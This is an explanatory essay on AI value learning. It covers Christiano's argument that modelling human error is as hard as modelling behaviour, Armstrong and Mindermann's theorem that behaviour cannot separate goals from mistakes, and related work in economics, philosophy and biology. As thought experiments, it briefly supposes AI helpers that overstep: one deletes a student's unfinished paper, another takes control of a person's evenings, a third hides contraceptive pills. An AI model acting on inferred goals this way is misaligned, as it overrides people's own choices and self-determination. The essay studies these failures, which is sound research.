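# Modelling human error apart from human goals, and why it may be as hard as modelling all human behaviour

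## The claim and the ideas it rests on

People often make mistakes that keep them from reaching their own goals. They misjudge how long a job will take, or give in to a temptation they had resolved to resist. Anyone who wants to help them do better, whether a friend, a doctor or a computer program, needs some idea of which choices reflect what they want and which are mistakes. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use the terms goal inference and value learning for the wider task of working out a person's goals from their behaviour, so that a machine can act on those goals. In 2015 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), argued that describing human mistakes is probably no easier than describing human behaviour in full.

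*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects the work to take two weeks, and finishes late. Shah and colleagues treat this as a classic case of the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take. If they are right, the student wanted to finish on time, and a helper should get her to start sooner. But her behaviour also fits other goals. Perhaps she overestimated the time and wanted to finish even later than she did. Perhaps she likes staying up all night to write. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that reaches a conclusion like this last one and deletes the unfinished paper so that she can enjoy writing it again.

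Each reading explains everything she did, so it is hard to say what justifies choosing the planning fallacy, though almost everyone would choose it without hesitating.

### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano's essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, begins with a plan for helpful AI. The system watches what a user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and tries to improve the world according to them, perhaps asking questions along the way. Researchers could start on this immediately with real applications, and he called it a particularly promising angle on AI safety. But he worried about the plan's optimistic assumption that one can model a human as an imperfect rational agent and extract the values the human imperfectly pursues.

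To isolate that assumption, he removed the other difficulties. He supposed that we have unlimited computation and the complete human policy, a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The easy goal inference problem is to find, from this table, "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants".

No science could produce such a table. *What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) explains that getting this kind of data would mean putting a human into an arbitrarily complicated simulated environment, with fake memories of their life so far, and seeing what they do. (Ambitious value learning is the attempt to learn a person's goals well enough that a machine could pursue them better than the person can.) Such data would remove several practical problems. The machine would no longer have to act on goals it had only partly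 learned, for instance, or rely on goals it had learned in circumstances unlike the present ones.

The student's table would list what she does with a paper of any length and any deadline, with her supervisor in the room, or a week after reading about the planning fallacy. It would also list her answers to questions, including the question of what she wanted. It would not label any of her actions as mistakes. One entry has her finishing late, and another has her telling a friend who asks that she regrets not starting sooner. Whether the regret is a better guide to her goals than the month of conduct is a further judgement that the table does not contain. This is why Christiano could call the problem both easy and wide open. He thought it would stay tough even for a human in a toy universe who makes relatively simple decisions. He allowed that cognitive science might one day yield an answer,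 but thought it much more likely to show that the question was not well defined.

He assumed an impossible table for a practical reason. He expected ordinary progress in AI to produce machines that predict people fairly well and perform as well as experts, and he wanted to know what controlling AI would require beyond that.

The set-up assumes that a person has stable values to find. A reader of Shah's post objected that someone with different life experiences becomes a different person with different values, so entries based on fake memories may reveal little about the original person. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are now, with their real memories, and adding only experiences from the present onwards. He also conceded that if different experiences do make a different person with different values, the problem affects any scheme in which an AI system maximises a person's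 true utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes). A helper with a shorter horizon might avoid the problem, because what the student wants this year may be stable enough to act on.

Christiano first published the essay on his blog in 2015. It reappeared in 2018 on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, in a sequence of posts on value learning, and Shah (2018) summarised it in *Alignment Newsletter #31* on 5 November. By then, two other researchers had stated the problem mathematically.

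### Policies, reward functions and planners

The vocabulary comes from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). A policy, written π, is a complete description of what a person would do in every situation, so Christiano's lookup table is a policy. His table takes sequences of observations as input, while the paper's policies take the current state of the environment, but a state can include the whole history, so the difference doesn't matter here. A reward function, written R, represents the person's goals by giving each combination of situation and action a number, which in the paper is between −1 and 1.

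Something has to connect the goals to the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call it the planner, p: a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. All of the person's good sense goes into the planner, along with every bias and limit. The equation

$$p(R) = \pi$$

then means that this planner, working from these goals, produces this behaviour. Any pair of planner and reward function that satisfies the equation is a decomposition of the policy. An error model, the thing that Christiano thought so hard to write down, is the imperfect part of the planner: an account of how a person's choices depart from what their goals call for.

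A simulation by Shah and colleagues shows that agents with the same goals can behave differently because they plan differently. The agents move around a small grid where some squares carry rewards and others penalties. A short-sighted agent, which plans only a few steps ahead, goes straight to a nearby reward and misses a larger one further away. A second agent overvalues whatever is near in time and does not foresee that it will do so. It sets out for the large reward but stops at a small one on the way. A third agent has the same bias but foresees it, so it takes a longer and more dangerous path to avoid the small reward. Someone who took each route as a direct expression of the agent's goals would wrongly conclude that the goals differed.

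The student example shows the opposite difficulty, that a single policy can be decomposed in several ways. In one decomposition, R assigns a high value to finishing by the deadline, and p plans sensibly except that it underestimates the time every job takes by half. In another, R assigns a high value to writing at night, and p makes no mistakes. Both pairs produce the same late paper.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function R from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Only R is of interest, but inferring it requires some knowledge of the planner p. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP (2020), suggested to Rohin Shah that to learn what people are trying to do, "we need to figure out how they're trying to do it", and Shah agreed.

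### Error as noise

The usual way to meet that need is to assume a planner. Most methods take the person to be either flawless or flawless with some randomness added, and the standard form of the randomness is Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better options more often:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here P(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in situation s. Q(s, a) is the value of that action: its immediate reward plus the expected value of acting as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting somewhat less. The sum is over all the actions available to the person. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the person picks the better option.

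If two options differ in value by 1 and β is 1, the person picks the better one with probability e/(e + 1), or 73% of the time. At β = 0 they pick each option half the time, and at β = 3 they pick the better one 95% of the time. Researchers can also estimate β from a person's own behaviour. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) outlines a test that would use parameters fitted to someone's earlier movements to guess where that person is heading next. But the formula contains only the product of β and the difference in value, so someone who cares twice as much about an outcome and whose β is half as large will choose in exactly the same way. Even this very simple planner therefore leaves a little of the student's problem unsolved.

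The formula's larger defect appears when someone keeps making the same mistake. If each of the student's papers is one choice between finishing on time and finishing late, and finishing on time is worth 1 more to her, then with β at 1 the formula gives her a 27% chance of being late with each paper. Taking the choices as independent, the probability that she is late with ten in a row is about two in a million. If she preferred lateness by the same margin, that probability would be about 4%, some 22,000 times higher. An observer who relies on the formula, and who began with no opinion either way, will therefore wrongly conclude with near certainty that she likes to be late. Armstrong and Mindermann, drawing on earlier work by Evans and colleagues, make the general point that people depart from rationality in systematic ways, and that repeated suboptimal actions distort any inference that treats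 errors as noise.

### From copying a person to improving on one

Whether a wrong error model does harm depends on what the machine is for. If the aim is to do what an expert does, accurate prediction is enough, because a machine that can predict the expert's next move can make that move. Nobody has to decide which of the expert's habits reflect good judgment and which are just tics, since the machine copies both.

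Christiano expected that, in the long term, many important uses of AI would require better decisions than the available human experts can make, and he thought AI would be hardest to control in those uses. Copying humans is not enough there, because a perfectly accurate model leads to human mimicry "and no farther", so an exact model of the student, for example, misses the deadline whenever she does.

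According to Shah's summary in *Alignment Newsletter 31*, a system that infers a reward function by assuming that humans act optimally, and then maximises it, will reproduce human behaviour but not surpass it. Any improvement has to come from the model of human error, which specifies the parts of the human policy that a helper should discard and, by implication, the parts it should keep. That is why Christiano called the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

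The student's case supports his claim. If her mistake is in estimating time, a helper should keep her goal of publishing and change when she starts. If her mistake is taking on papers at all, because she overestimates how much she will enjoy having written them, the helper should talk her out of the next one. Her behaviour and the helper's skill are the same in both cases, so the difference in help comes entirely from the error model.

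The word "mimicry" is somewhat loose. A tireless copy of a good surgeon would greatly help patients who have no surgeon within reach, though it would still be no better than the surgeon.

### Three claims and a concession

Christiano gave several reasons to doubt that a good error model would be easy to develop. They amount to three claims, and one could be wrong without making the others wrong.

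Christiano did not think that a model of human imperfections was "likely to be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behavior", though he did not prove this. The error models then in use were very simple. They either added random noise to the observations of the expert or randomised choices with a bias towards better actions, as in the Boltzmann formula. He wrote that human decisions come out of a complicated mess of interacting processes, and that people are not rational agents with some noise on top. But he was comparing a model of how people depart from their goals with a complete model of what they do, and the easy goal inference problem requires only a reasonable approximation to what someone wants. A rough model that catches a person's larger mistakes might be far shorter than a complete one and still help a good deal.

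The claim about standards is more philosophical. Calling a choice a mistake means comparing it with what a perfect version of the person would have done, and Christiano doubted that there is any good answer to what that would be. If there is a principled answer to what the human brain optimises, he thought the best bet was something like reproductive success, which "isn't the answer we are looking for" and would be little use to the student.

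He also denied that machine learning could fill the gap. Engineers who cannot write a model down usually train one on data, and the standard measure of how good it is is its accuracy. But a model in which the student misjudged her time and a model in which she enjoys the late nights can agree on every entry in the table, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. Armstrong and Mindermann later proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

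Someone could accept this claim about accuracy and still reject the claim about difficulty. Perhaps a page of well-chosen assumptions about human error would be enough, and the only problem is that no amount of behavioural data could identify the right assumptions. In that case, we would need to judge what counts as a mistake, but we wouldn't need a complete science of behaviour. If the claim about difficulty is right, writing down the model would be an enormous job even for people who agreed on every such judgement.

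Christiano granted that goal inference already worked in sufficiently narrow domains, where people can behave more or less rationally and a simple error model is approximately right, and that this had been good enough so far. His example was driving from point A to point B. The destination is rarely in doubt, and a driver who wanders a little within the lane looks like a rational agent with some noise added. He doubted that the approach would carry over to designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, because the consequences of such decisions extend beyond any simple domain. He allowed that someone might build a general solution with inverse reinforcement learning in simple domains as a component, and that it might not even be very complicated, but he expected it to need new ideas. He preferred to avoid the division between goals and errors, and to define what people want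 through a process of guided deliberation.

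## Proofs that behaviour does not separate goals from errors

Christiano claimed that a model can predict a person perfectly without determining which of their choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this in one line. Most of their paper is about the harder question of whether a preference for simple explanations can determine which choices are mistakes.

Like Christiano, they give the observer the person's complete policy, and they also tell it how the world responds to every action. The observer lacks only a way to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

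### Fruit in the morning, cake in the evening

Suppose a man always has fruit and cake in his kitchen, and he eats fruit every morning and cake every evening. His policy has two entries, one for each meal. A reward function for him is four numbers, one for each food at each meal, and a planner is any rule that turns four such numbers into a choice of food for each meal.

Most people would guess that he wants to eat fruit at both meals but that his resolve fails by the evening. In a model of this guess, fruit has a reward of 1 and cake a reward of 0 at both meals. The planner picks the food with the higher reward in the morning and picks cake in the evening whatever the rewards are. This pair of rewards and planner produces his menu exactly, as do the other four pairs in the table.

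| Reading | What he wants | How he chooses | What he eats | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | Fruit at both meals | Picks what he wants in the morning; picks cake in the evening regardless | Fruit, then cake | Fruit, then fruit |
| Contented | Fruit in the morning, cake in the evening | Picks what he wants | Fruit, then cake | Fruit, then cake |
| Contrary | Cake in the morning, fruit in the evening | Picks what he wants least | Fruit, then cake | Cake, then fruit |
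| Habit | Nothing in particular | Follows the same routine regardless | Fruit, then cake | Anything |
| Inverted temptation | Cake at both meals | Picks what he wants least in the morning; picks cake in the evening regardless | Fruit, then cake | Cake, then cake |

A reader can check a row by applying its rule to the wants. In the contrary reading, he wants cake in the morning but picks what he wants least, so he has fruit, and the same rule gives him cake in the evening. All five readings fit every day so far and will fit every future day. They differ only in what would help him. A helper that has inferred a reward function serves whatever that function scores highest, so it could serve him any possible menu, depending on which reading it inferred.

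Armstrong and Mindermann call the contented, contrary and habit readings degenerate. The contented reading combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. The contrary reading reverses the sign of both, so the rewards become penalties and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The habit reading combines an indifferent planner, which returns the same policy whatever the goals, with a reward of zero everywhere. The contented reading looks like an ordinary account of someone's tastes when it covers a day of two meals, but it looks much stranger over a whole life, because the same reward function would also give the man the full reward whenever he spilled a drink or missed a train.

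The inverted temptation reading is as detailed as the temptation reading, with both signs reversed. On this reading, he wants cake at breakfast but reliably picks fruit. That seems natural rather than perverse if he grew up with a rule against cake at breakfast, which he still obeys but has never agreed with. A friend who believed this might think it kind to serve him cake in the morning.

In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong lists five candidates of this general form for any human policy. He also describes a simple agent whose goals are ambiguous even though it has none of the messiness of human beings. It presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a different button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case the switch coerces it. It may want to press the second, in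 which case the switch frees it. Or the switch may change what it wants. All three accounts are consistent with the agent's program, which is fully known.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

The first half of the theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. For example, even if the man loathed fruit above everything else, the rule "fruit in the morning and cake in the evening, whatever he wants" would still have him eat fruit at breakfast.

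The other half starts from the planner. Any planner that can produce a given policy does so under some reward function, so behaviour rules out very few planners. The man's choice of fruit and then cake rules out a planner that always picks the same food for both meals, whatever he wants, but it does not rule out perfect rationality or perfect contrariness.

Forbidding planners that ignore goals, on the grounds that they aren't planning anything, would not remove the problem. The contrary reading uses a planner that responds to every want the man has, and it fits his behaviour as well as the other readings do.

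Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew that behaviour does not fully determine rewards. For instance, doubling all of a person's rewards leaves the best course of action the same, so a helper does not need to know the scale. More varied observation can resolve some other ambiguities. If the man's kitchen held only cake in the evenings, an observer could not tell whether he would have preferred fruit, but could put fruit there and see what he chose. Armstrong and Mindermann add an ambiguity that arises when the person may be making mistakes. Watching the man in a thousand differently stocked kitchens need not remove it, because each interpretation of his goals can be paired with a planner that fits his behaviour in all of them.

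His words do not remove the ambiguity either, because what he says is part of his policy. If he says over his cake that he wishes he had more willpower, we can still interpret him as content and the remark as another thing he likes to do.

In the language of probability, what an observer needs is the chance that someone with goals R would behave as the man does:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

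The sum runs over planners, and P(p) is the probability the observer gives each planner before seeing any behaviour. The left-hand side cannot be calculated without P(p). An observer who begins 60% confident in the temptation reading and 40% confident in the contented one will have the same confidence in each after ten years of breakfasts, because every breakfast had a probability of one under both readings. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's point that statements about what is do not imply any statement about what ought to be without a further assumption. They call the further assumptions an observer needs normative assumptions. These are beliefs about what counts as a goal or a mistake, and observed behaviour cannot establish them.

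### What a helper stands to lose

Regret measures the cost of serving the wrong goals. If V is the total reward that a policy can expect to collect, then the regret of policy π for reward function R is the best achievable total minus the total that π achieves:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi}$$

Armstrong and Mindermann take over a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for a machine that sees a corrupted version of its own reward. In the new setting the machine sees a corrupted version of ideal behaviour, namely what an imperfect person does. Whatever policy π the helper adopts,

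$$\max_{R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\pi',\,R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

For any plan the helper chooses, there is a reward function under which the plan's regret is at least half the worst regret any plan could incur.

In the example of the man's two meals, rewards lie between −1 and 1, so a helper that serves the wrong food can lose 2 points at each meal and 4 in a day. Any fixed menu loses all 4 if the man scores both of its foods at −1 and both alternatives at 1. In the worst case, a helper that tosses a coin at each meal loses 1 point a meal on average, or 2 a day, which is half as much. The paper considers only helpers that do not toss coins, but the example gives an idea of where a factor of one half can come from.

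This is a worst case over every possible reward function, including many that no human has ever held, so it doesn't predict how well a real helper would do. The result was also less original than the rest of the paper. NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that published the paper, has put referees' reports online. One referee thought that extending Everitt's bound to human preferences had taken little work, and advised giving the theorem less emphasis and the argument about simplicity more.

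A helper that had found the right decomposition could still do harm. On the temptation reading, the man collects 1 point a day and could collect 2, so a helper that scores itself by his reward function gains a point a day by taking control of his evenings. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann observe that the robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. They concede that their formalism does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

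### The same ambiguity in standard formulas

The five readings describe a man who never varies, but the Boltzmann formula, which allows for variation, has the same ambiguity. For a choice between two foods it reduces to

$$P(\text{cake}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

where Δ is how much more cake is worth to the man than fruit. If Δ and β are both 1, he picks cake 73% of the time. If fruit is worth 1 more and β is −1, so that he leans towards the worse option, the two minus signs cancel and he again picks cake 73% of the time. Unlike a change of scale, reversing both signs changes which food a helper should serve.

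In practice researchers require β to be positive, which is a mild normative assumption that people choose what is better for them more often than not. This assumption stops working once β may differ between situations. Suppose that fruit is worth 1 more than cake to the man at both meals, and that his β is 1 in the morning and −1 in the evening. He then picks fruit on 73% of mornings and cake on 73% of evenings. A man whose β is 1 all day, and who prefers fruit by 1 in the morning and cake by 1 in the evening, makes the same choices at the same rates. These two cases are the temptation and contented readings with noise added. Requiring β to be positive in every situation assumes in advance that the temptation reading is false.

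Economists had already met a related problem in dynamic discrete choice, where they estimate what people want from a series of decisions whose consequences arrive over time. John Rust (1994), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that choices alone do not determine both the rewards and the discount factor, which is the weight a person gives to later rewards. Suppose that eating cake in the evening makes the next morning worse by 2 points. A man who gives the morning no weight and enjoys cake 1 point more than fruit values cake 1 point more overall. A man who gives the morning full weight and enjoys cake 3 points more also values it 3 − 2 = 1 point more overall, so both pick cake 73% of the time. If ignoring tomorrow is a mistake, the first man needs help, because cake gives him 1 point more pleasure than fruit but makes his next morning 2 points worse, while the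 second man is doing well as he is.

Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out how much an economist has to assume to infer the values of options from people's choices. If the economist fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the random part of people's choices, and the value of one reference option, the data determine the values of the remaining options. Economists routinely make these estimates, but they rely on assumptions that the choices did not supply.

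### Why simpler explanations do not settle it

Scientists often have many explanations for the same data, and they generally prefer the simplest. For example, infinitely many curves pass through four points on a straight line, but scientists would generally choose the line. No-free-lunch theorems show that no method can succeed without assumptions, and a preference for simplicity is the usual way around them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference does not work for separating goals from errors, and this argument is the new part of their paper.

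Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million nines has low complexity because a very short program prints it, while a string of a million random digits has high complexity because there is usually no better way to produce it than to list it. The question is whether, of all the pairs of planner and reward function that fit a person's behaviour, the one with the shortest program is the sensible one.

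Suppose that someone has written down any pair that fits. One more short instruction, "apply p to R", then yields the policy, so the policy cannot be much more complex than the pair:

$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c$$

The constant c is the length of the extra instruction. Now suppose instead that someone has written down the policy. Short instructions turn it into any of the degenerate pairs. For the habit reading, output the policy whatever the goals are, and add a reward of zero. For the contented reading, give 1 to whatever the policy does, and add a loop that looks for the highest score. So

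$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(\pi) + c$$

Together, the inequalities imply that every degenerate pair's complexity is within a small constant of that of the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. The sensible pair can therefore be at most a few instructions simpler than any degenerate pair.

The argument depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the temptation reading and every other pair takes millions of symbols, which would make the temptation reading the simplest. Complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if it can convert any pair that fits to each degenerate pair, and any pair to its negative, without adding more than c to the length. This condition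 comes close to assuming the conclusion, but it is modest because the conversions need only a loop, a comparison and some minus signs, which every ordinary programming language has.

The negative pair is more troubling than the degenerate ones. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. The pair (−p, −R) then produces the same policy as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel, and it has almost the same complexity, because it differs only by those signs. Negating both parts turns the temptation reading into the inverted temptation reading, and fruit at every meal into cake at every meal. An inspector might notice that a degenerate pair is empty, but couldn't tell a sensible pair from its negative by their structure, which is exactly the same.

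Explanations of comparable complexity can still differ greatly in probability, because the usual way to turn simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of program. If the minus signs add ten bits, the pair without them is 1,024 times more probable. A strict believer in simplicity could therefore end up confident in one of the two, but that confidence would come from the programming language and not from evidence about the man. In a language built around minimisation, the extra signs might fall on the other pair. A NIPS referee raised a related concern about an earlier draft, that such results mean less the larger the constant is, and that the draft put no upper limit on it. The published version does not give a number either.

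Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones puts the contented reading at a disadvantage, because its planner has to run the policy once for every available action. But the habit reading runs as fast as the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a way to speed up the contented and contrary readings if the planner has access to the reward function's code. Requiring only a simple reward function favours the habit reading, whose reward is zero, while requiring only a simple planner favours the contented reading. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it still allows hybrids, such as one in which the man follows a routine in the morning and pleases himself in the evening.

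These results use an idealised measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. Engineers use rougher penalties when they train models. In a note at the head of Armstrong's post, Shah pointed out that the proof does not clearly extend to those penalties, though he took the proof as a hint that they would fail too.

### What is still a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair can be, and that a pair and its negative are about equally simple. They also believe that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, but they call this a conjecture and admit that their case for it is mostly qualitative. They have no formal definition of "sensible", because finding one would nearly solve the whole problem.

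The first argument is that a sensible pair must contain a lot of detail, because it has to fix how large each bias is in every situation. For example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for goods, and seem to sway them more for chocolate than for wine, so the pair must get the size of each effect right. From such a pair one can compute how much the person loses through their mistakes at every moment of their life, which is a complicated quantity. For the contented and habit readings, this quantity is always zero.

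They then argue that much of this detail is not in the policy, because people who judge the same behaviour disagree about it. Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same acts. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A particular decomposition would therefore carry information about who made it and what they had recently heard. Finally, they point out that people have looked for a simple recipe for thousands of years without finding one, which they call indicative, though not a proof.

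Readers can fairly find this only suggestive. One NIPS referee complained that the paper made strong claims with very few facts to support them and involved no human performing any task. Another at first thought the crucial assumption of complexity lacked justification, but then found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the paper's score. The disagreement between judges could mean that a sensible decomposition needs a great deal of added information, or that several decompositions are sensible and a helper could safely use any of them.

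Readers of Armstrong's post argued about how many assumptions must be added to behaviour to separate goals from errors. One had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he thought this was enough to rule out the readings on which people want the opposite of what they do. Armstrong agreed that any particular bad reading is easy to exclude. Assuming that people are neither always rational nor always perverse excludes several at once. But he thought that very many other readings are simpler than the right one, and that anyone who kept excluding them until only the right one was left would in effect have specified it by hand. The reader replied that the theorem does not support this, that we have plenty of natural assumptions to choose from, and that a helper needs only a good enough reward function, not the unique correct one.

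An assumption that seems safe can lead a machine to the wrong conclusion about what people want. Suppose the machine assumes that people are much better than chance at getting what they want. If people were in fact making a disaster more likely than random behaviour would, the machine would have to infer that they wanted the disaster.

### The exact sense in which an error model is as hard

Christiano doubted that a model of human imperfections would be any easier to write down than a complete model of behaviour. The first inequality above makes one version of this claim precise. An exact planner and an exact reward function together specify the complete policy, because one further instruction is enough to compute any entry in it. The pair therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest complete description of what the person does. For example, an exact description of the man's evening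 lapses would have to cover what he does when he has guests, when he has toothache and when the cake is stale, so it would also have to describe his evenings.

This version is true, but it covers only exact models. A very short rough model, such as "he means to eat fruit, but gives in after dinner", might predict 95% of his evenings. Whether that is good enough for a helper depends on how badly a slightly wrong error model distorts the inferred goals, which experiments would have to measure.

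It also covers the planner and the reward function together. For the planner alone, it gives only

$$K(p) \ge K(\pi) - K(R) - c$$

If a person's goals are simple, nearly all the complexity of their behaviour must be in the planner. The planner can be short if their goals are complicated, and in the contented reading it is a single loop. Many writers, including several whom Armstrong and Mindermann cite, think human values are very complicated. The more complicated they are, the simpler this inequality allows the planner to be.

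A long planner need not contain a long list of mistakes. To reproduce the man's behaviour exactly, his planner has to include his command of French and his knowledge of the way to the bakery, neither of which is an error. The inequality sets no lower limit on the length of the part that describes his errors.

The inequality also does not show that Christiano's easy goal inference problem is hard. In that problem the complete policy is given, so the difficulty depends on how much more information one needs to get from the policy to a sensible pair, and the inequality does not bound that amount. Choosing between the temptation reading and its negative takes one bit, and choosing one of 1,024 readings takes ten once somebody has listed them. Only the conjecture that sensible decompositions contain a great deal of extra information suggests that the remaining task is large.

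### Would the same argument defeat physics?

One objection to the case against simplicity is that it would also rule out using simplicity to find the laws of physics. Physicists split the history of the universe, E, into laws L and initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. This split also has degenerate versions. The initial conditions could be empty, with a single law that E happens, or they could be the whole of E, with laws that do nothing. Both are about as simple as the simplest split, for the reasons already given. The informal arguments also apply, since the laws of physics are complicated and physicists have searched for them for a long time without finishing. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws.

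A more technical form of the objection is that the complexity of the sensible pair matters only relative to that of the shortest program for the policy, since the policy is complex too. The theorems do not rule out that this shortest program works by applying the sensible planner to the sensible reward function. If it does, a search through programs in order of length would find the sensible pair first and the degenerate pairs slightly later, because each of those has to contain a program for the policy.

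Physicists need a proper split as well, because they ask what would have happened under other conditions. If the only law is "E happens", the answer to every such question is that nothing would have changed, which is absurd. It is therefore too quick to defend the original argument by saying that a helper wants R by itself, while physicists mostly want predictions, which are the same under every split that fits.

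There are better reasons to treat the cases differently. Physicists see the same laws act on many different starting conditions, such as when someone drops a ball or fires a laser, so they can learn the laws separately from any one starting condition. An observer sees a person's planner act on only one reward function, the person's own. The observer could try to vary it by paying the man to eat fruit, but would have to assume that he wants the money and knows how to get it. There is also good reason to think that the universe runs on fairly simple laws that stay the same whatever the starting conditions. There is much less reason to think that a brain contains a reward function and a separate planner that acts on it. The shortest program for the man's behaviour may describe dozens of interacting processes, none of which could reasonably be called his goal.

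The defender can also argue from the information about mistakes. A sensible pair yields both the policy and a complicated account of what the person loses by their errors, so a program for the pair should be longer than a program for the policy alone, unless the account of errors follows easily from the policy. The critic will say that it does follow easily if the shortest program for the policy already works by computing the sensible pair, and that to deny this is to assume the point at issue. The defender can say only that nobody has found an easy way to derive the errors from behaviour, which is weak evidence because nobody has found the shortest program for a human being either.

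I think the objection shows that the conjecture that the sensible pair is not the simplest remains unproven. It does not affect the theorem about planners and rewards, or the near-tie in simplicity between a pair and its negative. Physics has such near-ties too, such as between a law and the same law written with two minus signs that cancel, but an engineer would build the same bridge using either version. The choice between the temptation reading and its negative matters in practice because they imply opposite conclusions about which breakfast to give the man.

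Even if simplicity does favour one decomposition, it is unclear why anyone should trust that choice. Scientists trust simplicity partly because simple theories have correctly predicted new observations that complicated rivals got wrong. Decompositions cannot be compared this way, because they all make the same predictions about what the person will do. In the man's case, simplicity might well favour the reading in which he is content, since it needs no special rule for evenings, but a friend who has heard him resolve to give up cake would have reason to doubt that reading.

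### Kripke on mistakes

The philosopher Saul Kripke gives an arithmetical version of this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57, and who now works out that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different operation, which agrees with addition for smaller numbers and gives 5 for larger ones. Her past answers fit both meanings, but 125 is a mistake if the sceptic is right.

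Kripke argued that her being disposed to answer 125 all along does not show that she meant addition, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. If people mean whatever function matches the answers they are disposed to give, then someone who habitually forgets to carry is computing a different function perfectly rather than adding badly. This is the contented reading applied to sums. Counting only the answers people would give when they are not making a mistake is circular, because it relies on the idea of a mistake, which is what needed explaining.

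A policy is a complete list of a person's dispositions, so Kripke's objection applies directly to Christiano's lookup table. Kripke was writing about what people mean rather than what they want, though, and philosophers still dispute how much his objection proves. Some have looked to biology for the missing standard, defining a mistake as a capacity's failure to do what evolution selected it to do.

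## Reproductive success and bounded optimality as standards of error

Biology might provide a standard of error that can't be found in behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns what an observer can infer from a person's policy, and a policy doesn't record which of the person's ancestors left children, or why. If that history gives the brain a purpose, a mistake is a choice that fails to serve it, and an observer could identify mistakes without guessing what the person wants. Christiano thought that a principled search for what the brain optimises would most likely end at reproductive success. He rejected that answer in a single sentence, so this section examines how well it would have worked.

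### Why reproductive success is the leading candidate

The argument starts from how well the parts of living things fit together. An eye has a clear front surface, an iris that controls how much light gets in, and a lens that changes shape to focus it. Chance also changes species, but it does not assemble parts into something that works. Selection is the only known natural explanation for this fit. When an inherited difference helped organisms leave more offspring, it became more common, and such differences accumulated over many generations. Brains are at least as intricate as eyes, so the same explanation applies to them. People feel hunger and fear because ancestors who felt them left more descendants.

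Unlike behaviour alone, reproductive success also provides a definite standard for what counts as a mistake. By this standard, almost everyone who uses contraception is making one, as is every healthy man who has never donated sperm. Using records of 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and of their descendants, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) found in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society* that people with small families had more prosperous descendants, but not more of them. This counts against defending contraception on the grounds that parents of small families can do more for each child and so end up with more descendants in the long run.

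A helper that adopted this standard would therefore hide the pills. People would object, but that is only weak evidence against the standard, since people also object when someone hides the cake. The weak step in the argument is to infer that, because selection explains the brain, the brain pursues what selection favoured.

### Executing adaptations

An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped earlier generations reproduce. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, points out that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the past, and always partly about the conditions in which those generations lived. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, call present conditions irrelevant to the present design of organisms. They argue that when an animal's behaviour helps it reproduce today, its adaptations are operating in surroundings that resemble the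 old ones in the ways that matter.

Evolutionary psychologists say that people execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. The entry *adaptation executors* on the website LessWrong gives the example of taste. If taste buds maximised fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins might come to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. This doesn't happen, because taste evolved when calories were scarce, and evolution is too slow to have adjusted it to their recent abundance.

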